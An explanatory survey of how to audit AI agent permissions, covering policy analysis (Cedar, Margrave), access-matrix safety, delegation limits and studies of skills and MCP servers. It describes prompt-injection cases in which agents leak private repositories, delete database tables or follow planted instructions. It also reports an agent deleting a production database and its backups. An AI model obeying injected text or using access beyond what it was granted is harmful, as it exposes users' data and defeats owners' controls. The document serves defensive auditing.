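AWS's newer policy language, Cedar, leaves out features that would make policies hard to analyse. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024, *Cedar*) designed it so that the translation into logic is sound, complete and decidable. A solver comparing two policies can therefore always reach an answer, without missing a difference or raising a false alarm. The analysis took 75.1 milliseconds on average for their example policies.

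A solver with no rules about how groups can nest might raise a false alarm by reporting a problem that arises only if groups A and B each contain the other. Cedar's translation adds constraints that rule out such impossible arrangements.

In one example from Cutler and colleagues, a to-do list application has a rule that lets every user create lists and see which lists they own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. Suppose a developer replaces both with a single rule that allows the two actions for everyone except interns. The analysis shows that the versions differ and gives the specific case of Aaron, an intern who can no longer see his own lists. The original Zelkova reported only which policy, if either, was more permissive, without giving an example.

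*AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many security requirements can be written as Cedar policies. The people who review requirements and those who write policies can then use the same language, and the solver can check a policy against a requirement.

Even with a better solver, Cedar would still decide each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this is a limitation when an agent's permissions depend on the order of its actions. For example, the company might want to stop Coder from proposing changes once it has read a ticket from a stranger. Cedar could enforce this only if other software recorded what Coder had read and supplied that information with each request.

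The answer can also be wrong if the solver's rules are wrong or incomplete. *FAVA* (2026) describes a system that runs a solver on a graph of an agent's data sources and tools, and its guarantee covers only that graph. If the step that turns written instructions into the graph leaves out a rule, the proof will not reveal the omission.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

All these checks require somebody to know what to ask. Fisler and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody has written down the requirements. They imagine a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator hurriedly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

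The tool Margrave performs change-impact analysis, which compares the old policy with the new one and lists every request *q* for which old(*q*) ≠ new(*q*).

In the main Margrave example, a university lets professors assign and view both internal and external grades. Someone adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave finds eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not. In each, a teaching assistant, who may or may not also be a student, assigns or views one type of grade. Four of the eight involve external grades, which teaching assistants should not have access to. A person who saw the list could spot the mistake without having written a rule about external grades. After a correction, the list contains only requests involving internal grades.

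Margrave turns each attribute into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the requester is a student or whether the action is "assign". It stores a policy as a decision diagram, a branching chart with the questions in a fixed order and identical branches merged. To compare two policies, Margrave follows their diagrams together and labels each end point with both results, such as "not applicable before, permitted now".

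Merging branches saves a lot of work. Fisler and colleagues tried Margrave on the policy of a real program for managing academic conferences. Its 50 yes-or-no questions have about a quadrillion possible combinations of answers, but the diagram had only 1,268 nodes. Building it took about two seconds on a computer of the time, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds.

The method has limits. Margrave left out complex conditions, and its raw output was rows of ones and zeros that few administrators would want to read. A bigger limit is that somebody still has to notice the bad entry, which was easy among eight changes but would be much harder among several hundred.

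### Can an agent ever acquire a given right?

So far the policy has stayed fixed while the auditor asked about it. If some principals can pass on their rights, the auditor also has to ask what the table could become. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned this into a precise question, which they called safety. In Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's (1976) *Protection in Operating Systems*, a protection system has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Its state consists of the current subjects, the current objects and the access matrix *A*. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and then changes the matrix, as in this example:

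GRANT-READ(*owner*, *friend*, *file*): if "own" is in *A*[*owner*, *file*], enter "read" into *A*[*friend*, *file*].

Commands are built from six basic operations: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A state is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it.

Under a literal definition of safety, almost every useful system is unsafe, because an owner can always give access away. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the system is safe. In the example, the auditor would remove the head of security and ask whether the agents could spread access to the customer database without her.

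They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every protection system. Their proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to a finite list of instructions. Turing machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state. The imitation works like this:

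| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| Cell number *i* of the tape | A subject *s*ᵢ |
| The cell after it | A subject that *s*ᵢ owns |
| The symbol *X* in the cell | *s*ᵢ holds a right called *X* over itself |
| The machine is at this cell, in state *q* | *s*ᵢ holds a right called *q* over itself |
| An instruction | A command that tests and changes these rights |
| Moving onto unused tape | A command that creates a new subject |

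Suppose the machine, on reading *X* in state *q*, must write *Y*, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command checks that the current subject has the rights *q* and *X* over itself and that its left-hand neighbour owns it. It then deletes both rights, gives the current subject *Y* over itself, and gives the neighbour *p* over itself. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

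An auditor usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether Mailer could ever read the customer database. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish six versions of the safety question and prove that this one, about a particular subject, object and right, is also undecidable.

Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove a particular system safe, and that algorithms can exist for restricted classes of systems. A given company may therefore still be able to establish whether its own system is safe.

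### Restricted systems with an answer

The first class that Harrison and colleagues found decidable allows each command only one basic operation. It is too limited to be useful, since a single command cannot both create a file and make its creator the owner. Tripunitara and Li later found that the proof wrongly assumed deletions could never matter, but they repaired it, so the result stands.

Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the number of possible tables is then finite. But with three possible rights in each of the example's 20 cells, there are 2⁶⁰ tables, or about a billion billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that deciding safety in this case is PSPACE-complete, like the hardest wildcard questions.

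Take-grant systems give a much better result. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the system. This holds even if subjects can create as many new objects as they like. The system has four fixed rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds.
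- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right it holds itself.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

These simple rules can have unexpected results. Suppose Support holds "take" over Coder, while Coder has no rights over Support. It looks as though rights can only move from Coder to Support. However, the two agents can move a right the other way:

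1. Coder creates a new agent, Helper, and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Support takes from Coder the "grant" right over Helper.
3. Support grants Helper its own right to read the customer database.
4. Coder takes that right from Helper.

Coder can now read the customer database. This required Support's cooperation, but a prompt injection in the ticket queue, which both agents read, might be enough to make Support cooperate.

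If every node in the system is an agent that can act, Coder can obtain a right exactly when a chain of "take" and "grant" rights, each pointing in either direction, connects it to a holder of that right. A program can check this by searching the graph once, so an auditor does not need to search by hand.

### Agents that create agents or grant access

In many agent systems, new rows can appear in the table while the agents work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes orchestrators that split up a task and assign the parts to other agents, which may delegate in turn, and the sequence is decided only at run time. An auditor needs rules for granting permissions that are simple enough to analyse, even though few companies will write rules as contrived as a Turing machine's.

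One such rule is that delegation can never add power. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply it to the tokens that let agents call tools. When an agent passes a token on, the new token keeps the same action and resource. Its budget of calls and its lifetime can stay the same or shrink, and the number of further delegations must fall each time:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

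Here *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the remaining number of delegations, and the primed letters describe the new token. The last condition guarantees that every chain of delegations ends. To find out who could ever read the customer database, an auditor can start from the agents that the policy lets read it and follow the permitted delegations. The answer holds as long as nobody edits the policy.

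Without a rule like this, it is safest to assume the worst case. If Support can create agents and freely pass on its rights, the auditor should assume that every agent it might create has all the permissions in Support's row. An agent that can edit the permissions table without restriction should count as having every permission in it.

### Finding dangerous combinations and impossible workflows

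AGENTCAP checks every tool call before it reaches an MCP server, and issues a short-lived token if the policy allows the call. It also analyses the policy before deployment. The policy lists capabilities, each permitting one action on one resource. For each capability, the policy can name others that an agent must already hold and groups that an agent must not hold together. It can also declare workflows, which list the capabilities a legitimate task needs.

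The analyser works out which pairs of capabilities an agent can hold in the same session, then checks whether the policy is too loose or too strict. A policy is too loose if an agent can hold access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages outside (the third query from the example table). It is too strict if the rules prevent an agent from ever holding everything a declared workflow needs.

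| Policy | Capabilities | Pairs | Prohibited pairs | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 8 | 28 | 6 | No sensitive read with an external send; no agent can ever obtain "delete customer" |
| Banking, after a correction | 11 | 55 | 9 | No sensitive read with an external send; all six workflows possible |

No agent could reach the "delete customer" capability, because the policy required an agent to hold other capabilities first but also barred the resulting combination. The banking policy had a similar fault, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected before the analysis in the table. Such faults can stay hidden for a long time because the policy looks cautious and nothing goes wrong until somebody needs the blocked action.

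The researchers wrote these small policies themselves, so the results show that the analysis can find real mistakes but not how often it would find them elsewhere. AGENTCAP's exclusions also work only in pairs, so if a company wants to forbid three groups of capabilities from occurring together, AGENTCAP forbids every pair among them, which could block legitimate work. It applies the exclusions only within one session, so an agent might read customer data in one session and send email in the next.

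On a benchmark of 949 tasks with simulated attacks, AGENTCAP reduced the share of successful attacks from 33% to zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 46% to 5% with the older GPT-4o. Without attacks, it lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3 with GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used an argument that the policy did not protect, or text from a source that the policy had not marked as untrusted. The analyser does not yet flag either omission, so a policy can pass the analyser's checks and still let an attacker choose who receives a payment.

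## Declared and effective permissions

Mailer may be able to read the customer database even if a solver proves that the company's table never lets it. The proof covers only Mailer's declared permissions, which are those listed in the table, a manifest or a policy. Its effective permissions are the operations it can perform when it runs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) counts every operation that an agent can cause a system to perform at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. So if Mailer can open a file containing the database administrator's password, it effectively has the administrator's permissions, even if it has never opened the file.

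Let *D* be an agent's declared permissions, *E* its effective permissions and *N* the ones its work requires. Ideally all three are the same. In practice, the table can be wrong in several ways:

| Error | In symbols | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared but impossible | In *D*, not in *E* | Reporting may write to the shared folder, but its password has expired | Work fails, and auditors study a risk that doesn't exist |
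| Declared but unneeded | In *D*, not in *N* | Support may read card numbers but only answers questions about deliveries | An attacker who controls Support gets the card numbers too |
| Possible but undeclared | In *E*, not in *D* | Mailer's account can read the customer database | Calculations from the table give false assurance |
| Missing agent | No row at all | An employee runs her own agent on a company laptop | Nobody checks the agent |

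Undeclared access and unneeded access call for different remedies. If Coder needs to run tests but nobody recorded this, someone should correct the table. If Mailer can read the customer database but doesn't need to, someone should remove the access. Recording that access instead would make the table accurate but leave the danger in place.

### How agents get undeclared access

The simplest cause is an inherited login. When a developer starts an agent on her laptop, it normally runs under her account, so it can open whatever she can, including tax documents that nobody decided to give it. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that MCP servers on the same machine also run with her account's permissions.

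Broad tokens have a similar effect on online services. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. If the user logs in with an older type of token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools that work on any repository open to that user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. The extra access is dangerous. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led one agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this. However, the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. This is probably why people issue the broad token once and leave it in place.

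Shared service accounts pool the permissions of everything that uses them. If Reporting uses the same database account as a maintenance program that deletes old tables, Reporting can delete tables as well.

Nested groups can change an agent's access without anyone editing the agent's own permissions. Suppose Mailer belongs to a group called Office Tools, and an administrator adds Office Tools to Operations so that its members can book meeting rooms. If members of Operations can also read the customer database, so can Mailer. The administrator was thinking about meeting rooms, so they have no reason to update Mailer's row.

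Shell access makes all of these problems worse, because an agent that can run commands can look for other credentials and use them. OpenAI warns that a shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass controls at higher levels, such as a harness's list of approved tools.

An agent can also reach a resource in several steps. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recounts one practitioner's unverified report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, along with its backups, because the same credentials worked on both. Separate credentials might not have been enough. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly may be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit the access policy, find a stored administrator token, or use a less restricted service to delete it. Jarmak concludes that an inventory has to trace each of these routes, since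 a list of the agent's named tools would include none of them. Any company can check whether its own agents have credentials that work on both the data and the backups.

### Agents that nobody listed

An auditor can often find an unregistered agent through the account or key it uses. This is harder on an employee's laptop, where the agent usually has no account of its own. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had installed at least one MCP server. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

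The usual monitoring tools each miss something. Network logs show an encrypted connection, often to a content delivery network that many unrelated services share, but not which program opened it. They show nothing if the model runs on the laptop. Software inventories list installed products, so they can miss a home-made agent, which may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer.

Watching how programs behave isn't enough to identify agents. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary development tools. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI. Their detector for Windows therefore tries to identify the service a program is connected to, and combines this with evidence from configuration files, installed software and the record of which programs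 have run.

The detector was tested on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and each test was repeated five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every harmless twin. The detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. The test was too small to give a reliable detection rate for a real company, but it supports the argument that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent.

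Timing was the detector's main weakness. When a model provider uses a shared delivery network, the detector can identify it only while Windows has the provider's domain name cached, which is one to five minutes. About one in three scans detected an agent that ran intermittently. The detector scans every hour, and if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans would all miss the agent about 4% of the time. The chances may not be independent, though, because scans at half past the hour could always miss an agent that runs at ten past. The detector also misses very short-lived agents and agents that connect to their model through an unlisted relay.

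Agents that run in a provider's cloud leave no trace on the laptop, so an auditor also has to look through accounts and keys. A detector shows only that an agent exists, so until someone investigates, the safest entry in the permissions table for an agent on an employee's laptop is everything the employee can do.

### What skill authors declare

Agent skills are useful for measuring undeclared access because a skill's author can declare tools at the top of its main file. In at least one major agent, this declaration only lets the agent use those tools without asking the user first. The agent can still use all its other tools, even though the declaration looks like a permission list.

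Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared these lists with what the skills could do. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which other people already scrutinise, and skills that hardly anyone uses. The scan worked as follows:

1. A language model read every file in the skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence of. Simple programs also searched for warning signs such as passwords in the code.
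2. Another check established whether the outside software that the skill refers to exists, and whether the skill fixes its version.
3. An agent ran the skill in a sandbox, which recorded its processes, tool calls and network activity. All but three of the skills went through this step.
4. For most of the skills, a model from a different company assessed the recording.

The first step produced these estimates:

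| Capability | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Read credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

A skill with shell access isn't necessarily malicious. The scan judged only about 5% of the listings malicious or suspicious. An installed skill can only direct the agent to use access the agent already has.

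Of the 6,061 listings whose header the software could read, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. The researchers compared these declarations with the capabilities they had found, using the five types of capability that both could express. They excluded credential access because the format has no way to declare it. Of the 770 declarations, 457 (59%) omitted something the skill could do, 304 (39%) included something for which the scan found no evidence, and 157 did both. The other 166 (22%) matched. Authors most often omitted shell commands and network access, and most often listed file reading without evidence that the skill did it.

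The two marketplaces differed sharply:

| | ClawHub | skillsmp |
|---|---|---|
| Listings with a readable header | 2,196 | 3,865 |
| Declared any tools | 388 (17.7%) | 382 (9.9%) |
| Share of declarations that understated the skill | 88% | 31% |

Skill authors on ClawHub were almost twice as likely as those on skillsmp to declare any permissions, but when they did, they were nearly three times as likely to leave something out. Pandey and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that skills on ClawHub tend to do more, which gives authors more to omit. The habits of a few publishers may also have affected the figure for skillsmp, where the average publisher contributed 4.1 listings to the sample, compared with 1.7 on ClawHub. A marketplace with more declarations does not necessarily have more complete ones.

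Listing a tool that a skill doesn't need has a more direct effect than omitting one that it does, because the agent no longer asks the user before using the listed tool. If the author omits a tool, the user still gets the prompt, but anyone who relies on the list will think the skill uses fewer tools than it does.

The 12.7% figure is reliable for this sample because it only requires counting which files contain a list. The 59% figure depends on the scanner being right about what each skill can do, which nobody has checked independently. Some of the researchers work for the company that built and runs the scanner, and the full results are not public. The sandbox runs offer some support, since 54 of the 91 declaring skills that used a comparable capability there used one they had not declared. However, most skills ran only once, with no comparison run without the skill. In the smaller group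 that had a comparison run, the agent used the shell without the skill too, so some of the undeclared activity may have come from the agent.

### Why enforcement reverses the error

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with the ones their code used. About a third of the apps requested more than they needed. More than half of those apps had one extra permission, and only 6% had more than four.

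Android enforces its permissions, which probably explains most of the difference. If a developer forgets to request access to the contact list, the app fails when it tries to read a contact, and the developer adds the permission. An unnecessary permission causes no failure, so it stays. Android's poor documentation added to the problem, since it gave the required permissions for 78 functions, while Felt and colleagues found 1,259 that required one. Some developers seem to have guessed, adding permissions until the app worked.

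An omission from an unenforced list breaks nothing, so the skill's author may never notice it. A skill that runs shell commands will run them whether or not the shell is listed, perhaps after one more prompt to the user. The lack of enforcement doesn't explain why 39% of the skill declarations also overstated something. Pandey and colleagues observe that authors tend to over-request permissions they can easily name, such as reading a file, and to miss more diffuse ones, such as making an outgoing connection.

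The labels on MCP tools are also unenforced, and many are uninformative. A tool can have labels for whether it is read-only and whether it is destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the labels on 98,291 tools from public servers. Over half had a value for the "destructive" label but were also labeled read-only, which makes the "destructive" label meaningless. Excluding one dominant publisher, the share was about a quarter. Only 3.1% of the tools were labeled destructive. The census did not test what the tools do, so it doesn't show how many others should have had that label.

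An auditor can use this pattern to decide what to look for. When a system enforces the declaration, the most likely error is an unnecessary permission. When nothing enforces it, the auditor should first look for access that the declaration omits.

### How much access is unneeded?

The largest figures for excess access come from outside the research on skills. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Some of the unused 99% in the cloud accounts may be needed for rare jobs or emergencies, but probably not most of it.

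*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares requested access with apparent need in MCP servers that connect agents to databases. The researchers searched 10,862 server records in two public collections, found 272 servers that used SQL, the standard language for database queries, and obtained the code for 254 of them. For each server, they noted the database permissions that its setup instructions requested and the operations that appeared in its code. They sorted both into three classes: reading data, changing data, and administering the database.

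In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of permissions than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers specified complete control of the database, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted data. One server's instructions recommended the most powerful type of account for reading three tables. Forty-six servers had working passwords or other database credentials in their code.

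The study may understate the excess because its three classes are coarse. A server that needs to read one table but can read a thousand counts as having no excess, because both fall in the read class. The study may also overstate the problem, because some servers accept whatever query the model writes, and the study could not detect operations that appear only when the server runs. Companies may also ignore the setup instructions and create a more limited account. The study therefore shows that developers routinely recommend too much access, but not how many companies follow their advice.

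To show the consequences, the researchers ran an analytics server that was supposed only to read data but had an administrator's credential. Malicious text led it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database's log recorded a normal operation by an authorised account. Their remedy checks each query on the computer that sends it, where the operating system can identify the process responsible, so it can apply different limits to two servers that share an account. In tests, it added an average of 28 microseconds to each query and reduced typical throughput by about 14%.

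*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of whether a skill did anything that the user's request did not authorise or require. For instance, one skill was supposed to record periods of focused work. When a user asked for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructed the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them to someone on Telegram.

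The SkillScope tool first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code. It picks out actions that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose, then writes user requests that should trigger them. It runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once with the suspicious action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task succeeded without it. The action counts as excess if it was unauthorised or if the task succeeded without it.

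Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 contained at least one suspicious action, and SkillScope confirmed excess actions in 6,590 (9.6% of the total). People checked a sample of 300 confirmed skills and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts, after weighting. That audit covered only skills SkillScope had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. In a separate test on 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope missed 5 of the 100 with excess actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It probably misses more in practice, because it has difficulty creating realistic tests for skills that need specialised files or a login to an outside service.

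The researchers also tried removing the excess actions. Only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked, partly because an action that is excessive for one request may be essential for another. When SkillScope instead rewrote the skills to perform these actions only if the request called for them, all 249 tasks worked, and the number of excess actions that occurred fell from 279 to 31.

It is easy to misread these figures side by side, because each study measured a different gap:

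| Study | What it compared | Result | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | A skill's listed tools with its apparent capabilities | 457 of 770 lists omitted something | Undeclared |
| Felt and colleagues | An app's requested permissions with those its code used | About a third of 940 apps had extra | Unneeded by the app |
| Ma and colleagues | A server's requested database access with operations in its code | 207 of 254 servers requested too much | Unneeded by the server |
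| Wu and colleagues | A skill's actions with the user's request | 6,590 of 68,312 skills did too much | Unauthorised or unneeded for the task |

The 59% from the skill lists and the 9.6% from SkillScope do not conflict, because whether a skill declares an action is separate from whether the user's task requires it. A skill may need every shell command it runs but declare none of them. Another may state that it sends reports to an outside address, then do so when the user wanted only a local copy.

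### Finding the effective permissions

Mailer's cell for the customer database is blank. To check whether Mailer really has no access, it is usually best to start with the database administrator, who can list every permission of the "mailer-prod" account, including those it gets through groups. This would reveal the problem with Operations and the meeting rooms. But the list covers only that account. If Mailer can read a file containing Reporting's password, the access it gains that way will be listed under Reporting. The auditor therefore has to find out which credentials Mailer can obtain and repeat the query for each one.

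Reading Mailer's code, instructions and configuration helps to find those credentials and can also reveal behaviour that a trial run would never trigger. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that permanently changed the agent's configuration. The skills' instructions didn't mention the script, so the sandbox never ran it. Reading the instructions is as important as reading the code. In the SkillScope study, 5,541 skills had excess actions in their instructions and 1,498 had them in their code, with some overlap.

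Automated tools that read code can miss a great deal. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a tool on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The tool caught all nine when it ran them, but when it read their code it caught only the two written in Python and missed the seven in JavaScript, which it could not interpret properly. The auditor should also read the installed copy, since *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their public registry entries. Reading the code cannot show what Mailer's account permits, because that depends on settings in the database.

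The most direct check is to try the forbidden operation. The tester should use Mailer's own account on the machine where Mailer runs and send the request directly to the database, bypassing the model. If the tester asks Mailer to read a customer record and Mailer declines, the account may still be able to read it. Jarmak recommends requiring a refusal from the system that enforces the limit, and also testing that permitted operations succeed. Without the second test, a network fault could look like a successful block. If Mailer can get temporary extra access, the tester should check that this access permits the intended operation but not similar destructive ones.

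These tests can do damage if the limit is missing, so it is best to use invented customer records and to try deletions only on a copy with the same access settings. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) used planted fake credentials, not real secrets, to test whether MCP servers would disclose files outside their proper scope. A test shows only what happened for one operation under one configuration, and Jarmak advises repeating it whenever a role, scope or tool changes.

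Logs are useful for finding undeclared access that an agent has already used. If the database's log shows "mailer-prod" reading a customer record, the blank cell is wrong. A refused request shows that a limit worked at that moment. If several agents share the account, however, the log may not show which one made the request.

Access that Mailer has never used will not appear in the log, just as the lender's excess permissions did not, because an unused permission produces no requests. Even ten years of logs with no reads of the customer database would not prove that Mailer can't read it. The log shows that *U*, the operations Mailer has successfully used, lies inside *E*, but not how much larger *E* is. The difference can be large. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of shell access in half of the skills they scanned, but saw shell use in only about one in twelve when they ran them.

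Checking every blank cell in all these ways would take a large company too long. It makes sense to query the policies of every sensitive resource, since software can do this regularly, and to save the tests for cells where a mistake could do serious harm.

### What the extra access could do

To decide which mistakes would be costly, OpenAI suggests looking at three properties of a deployment. None of them is a number, but they help to compare agents:

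- The **reachable surface** is everything the agent can read or do, and everywhere it can send data.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that remains possible after the company's controls have done their work.
- The **maximum completed effect**, worked out earlier for Mailer's emails, is the most the agent can do before someone else has to decide.

Suppose the company keeps its code on GitHub, and Coder runs on a token that a developer created for her own use. The table says that Coder can read tickets, read one repository and propose changes to it. The token lets it do much more:

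| Measure | Coder according to the table | Coder with the developer's token |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The ticket queue and one repository | The ticket queue and every repository the developer can reach, with 16 tools that can write |
| Effective blast radius | Flawed or malicious proposals that a reviewer might miss | Leaked code from any of those repositories, and damage wherever no rule blocks direct changes |
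| Maximum completed effect | A proposal that is waiting for review | Private code published to the world |

Requiring a second person to approve changes in every repository would reduce the blast radius, because Coder could no longer alter the software by itself. The reachable surface would stay the same, and so would the maximum completed effect if Coder could still copy private code into a public issue or comment. Nobody can reliably undo such a disclosure. Replacing the token with one that covers a single repository would reduce all three, provided that the developer's old token is not still in a file that Coder can read.

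## Combined permissions and flows between agents

Suppose the company has removed all undeclared access, so its four agents can do exactly what the table lists. Customer data can still leave the company by email, because Reporting can save it in the shared folder and Mailer can send it from there. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, and the separation-of-duty query returns no violations.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this "permission laundering". In their example, a single agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of the four calls, but nobody meant to let it send salaries outside the company.

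The argument that an auditor can't review permissions one by one has three premises:

1. Each entry in the table is acceptable on its own.
2. Agents pass on what they read.
3. The entries join up into a path from something the company wants to protect to somewhere it shouldn't go.

If all three premises hold, the table as a whole permits an outcome that no single entry permits. An auditor can check the third by calculation.

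### Tracing data through the table

Treat every read as an arrow from a resource to an agent, and every write, send or proposed change as an arrow from an agent to a resource. To find everywhere that customer data could go:

1. Mark the customer database.
2. Mark every agent that can read a marked resource.
3. Mark every resource that a marked agent can write to, send through or propose changes to.
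4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds no new marks.

| Round | New agents | New resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support and Reporting, which read the customer database | Ticket queue (through Support), shared folder (through Reporting) |
| 2 | Coder, which reads the queue, and Mailer, which reads the folder | Code repository (through Coder), external email (through Mailer) |
| 3 | None | None |

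Only two agents can read customer data directly, but the data can reach all four and can leave the company through Mailer. The procedure always ends because this table has only nine things to mark. A program needs to use each entry only once, so the calculation stays fast even with thousands of rows.

The arrows lead back from external email to Mailer, the shared folder, Reporting and the customer database, so an outsider could receive customer data. The code repository and ticket queue are not on any of these paths, so under this table the company's source code can't leave by email.

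The same procedure works for incoming text. The auditor marks the ticket queue first, because strangers can write tickets. Support and Coder read the queue, and Coder can propose changes to the code repository, so the auditor marks those next. Nothing else needs marking. An instruction hidden in a ticket can therefore reach Support, Coder and a proposed change to the software, but not Reporting or Mailer. Those two could still leak the customer list by mistake, but not because of an instruction in a stranger's ticket.

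This result depends on the table including everyone who can write to each resource. The example table has no rows for customers. If customers type their own names and delivery notes into a web form that saves them in the customer database, strangers can write to the database too. An instruction in a delivery note could then pass from Reporting to Mailer. The table also doesn't show how Support's answers get from the queue to the customers. Whatever delivers them is another way for data to leave the company, so it needs a row.

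The short table can also make a path look riskier than it is. Mailer's cell lists "send", but its full entry allows only addresses on the supplier list and attachments from the schedules subfolder. If the mail server enforces these limits, customer data can reach only suppliers, and only if it gets into an attachment or the text of a message.

### Do agents pass on what they read?

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested this with 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. In each one, a coordinating agent delegated work to another agent. The scenario included a set of private fields and specified which ones the task required. The researchers then looked for unneeded fields in three places:

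| Place | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Final output to the user | 27.2% |

In one health care workflow, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. An audit of the confirmation alone would have missed this disclosure.

According to the paper's abstract, an output-only audit misses 41.7% of violations, but this seems to understate the problem. 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere and 27.2% leaked in the output, so 41.7% of *all* runs leaked only internally, which is about three-fifths of the runs that leaked. However, the benchmark counts any unneeded field that one agent sends another as a leak, even if the company would be fine with the second agent seeing it. The models tested were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

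Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, specified which agents had permission to receive each piece of information. They ran 485 scenarios with no attacker, starting with two agents and then adding more in various arrangements. Disclosure to the added agents was 0% by definition in the two-agent version but reached as much as 52.2% in the larger ones, which is high for agents doing ordinary work. The rate of visible leakage stayed at 61–63% throughout, so a test that didn't track who received the data would have shown almost no difference.

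Changing the framework, the software that connects the agents, changed the leakage rate by a factor of up to 150 even when the arrangement of agents stayed the same. An auditor therefore can't apply a rate measured on one system to another. But the second premise doesn't require a particular rate, only evidence that agents can pass on what they read without anyone attacking them.

### How often do acceptable parts combine into harm?

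One could reject the first premise and argue that Mailer's permission to read the shared folder was never acceptable, because the folder might contain customer data. This objection supports the case against reviewing entries one by one, because a reviewer can discover that risk only by looking at Reporting's row.

It is less clear how common harmful combinations are. Jiang and colleagues cite a testing tool that found 365 vulnerabilities that each involved several tools, across 19 of 20 real agent applications. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer in a scan of 1,587 agent skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories. Independent analysts confirmed 53 problems within individual skills, but the scanner found only two harmful combinations, even though it checked each skill as if the user had installed all the others.

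One of these combinations paired a skill that retrieves old conversations with one that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The skills came from different authors and shared no files, but one agent could use both. In a test, the researchers planted a malicious instruction in a stored conversation that also contained a fake billing key. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. The scan of individual skills had flagged neither.

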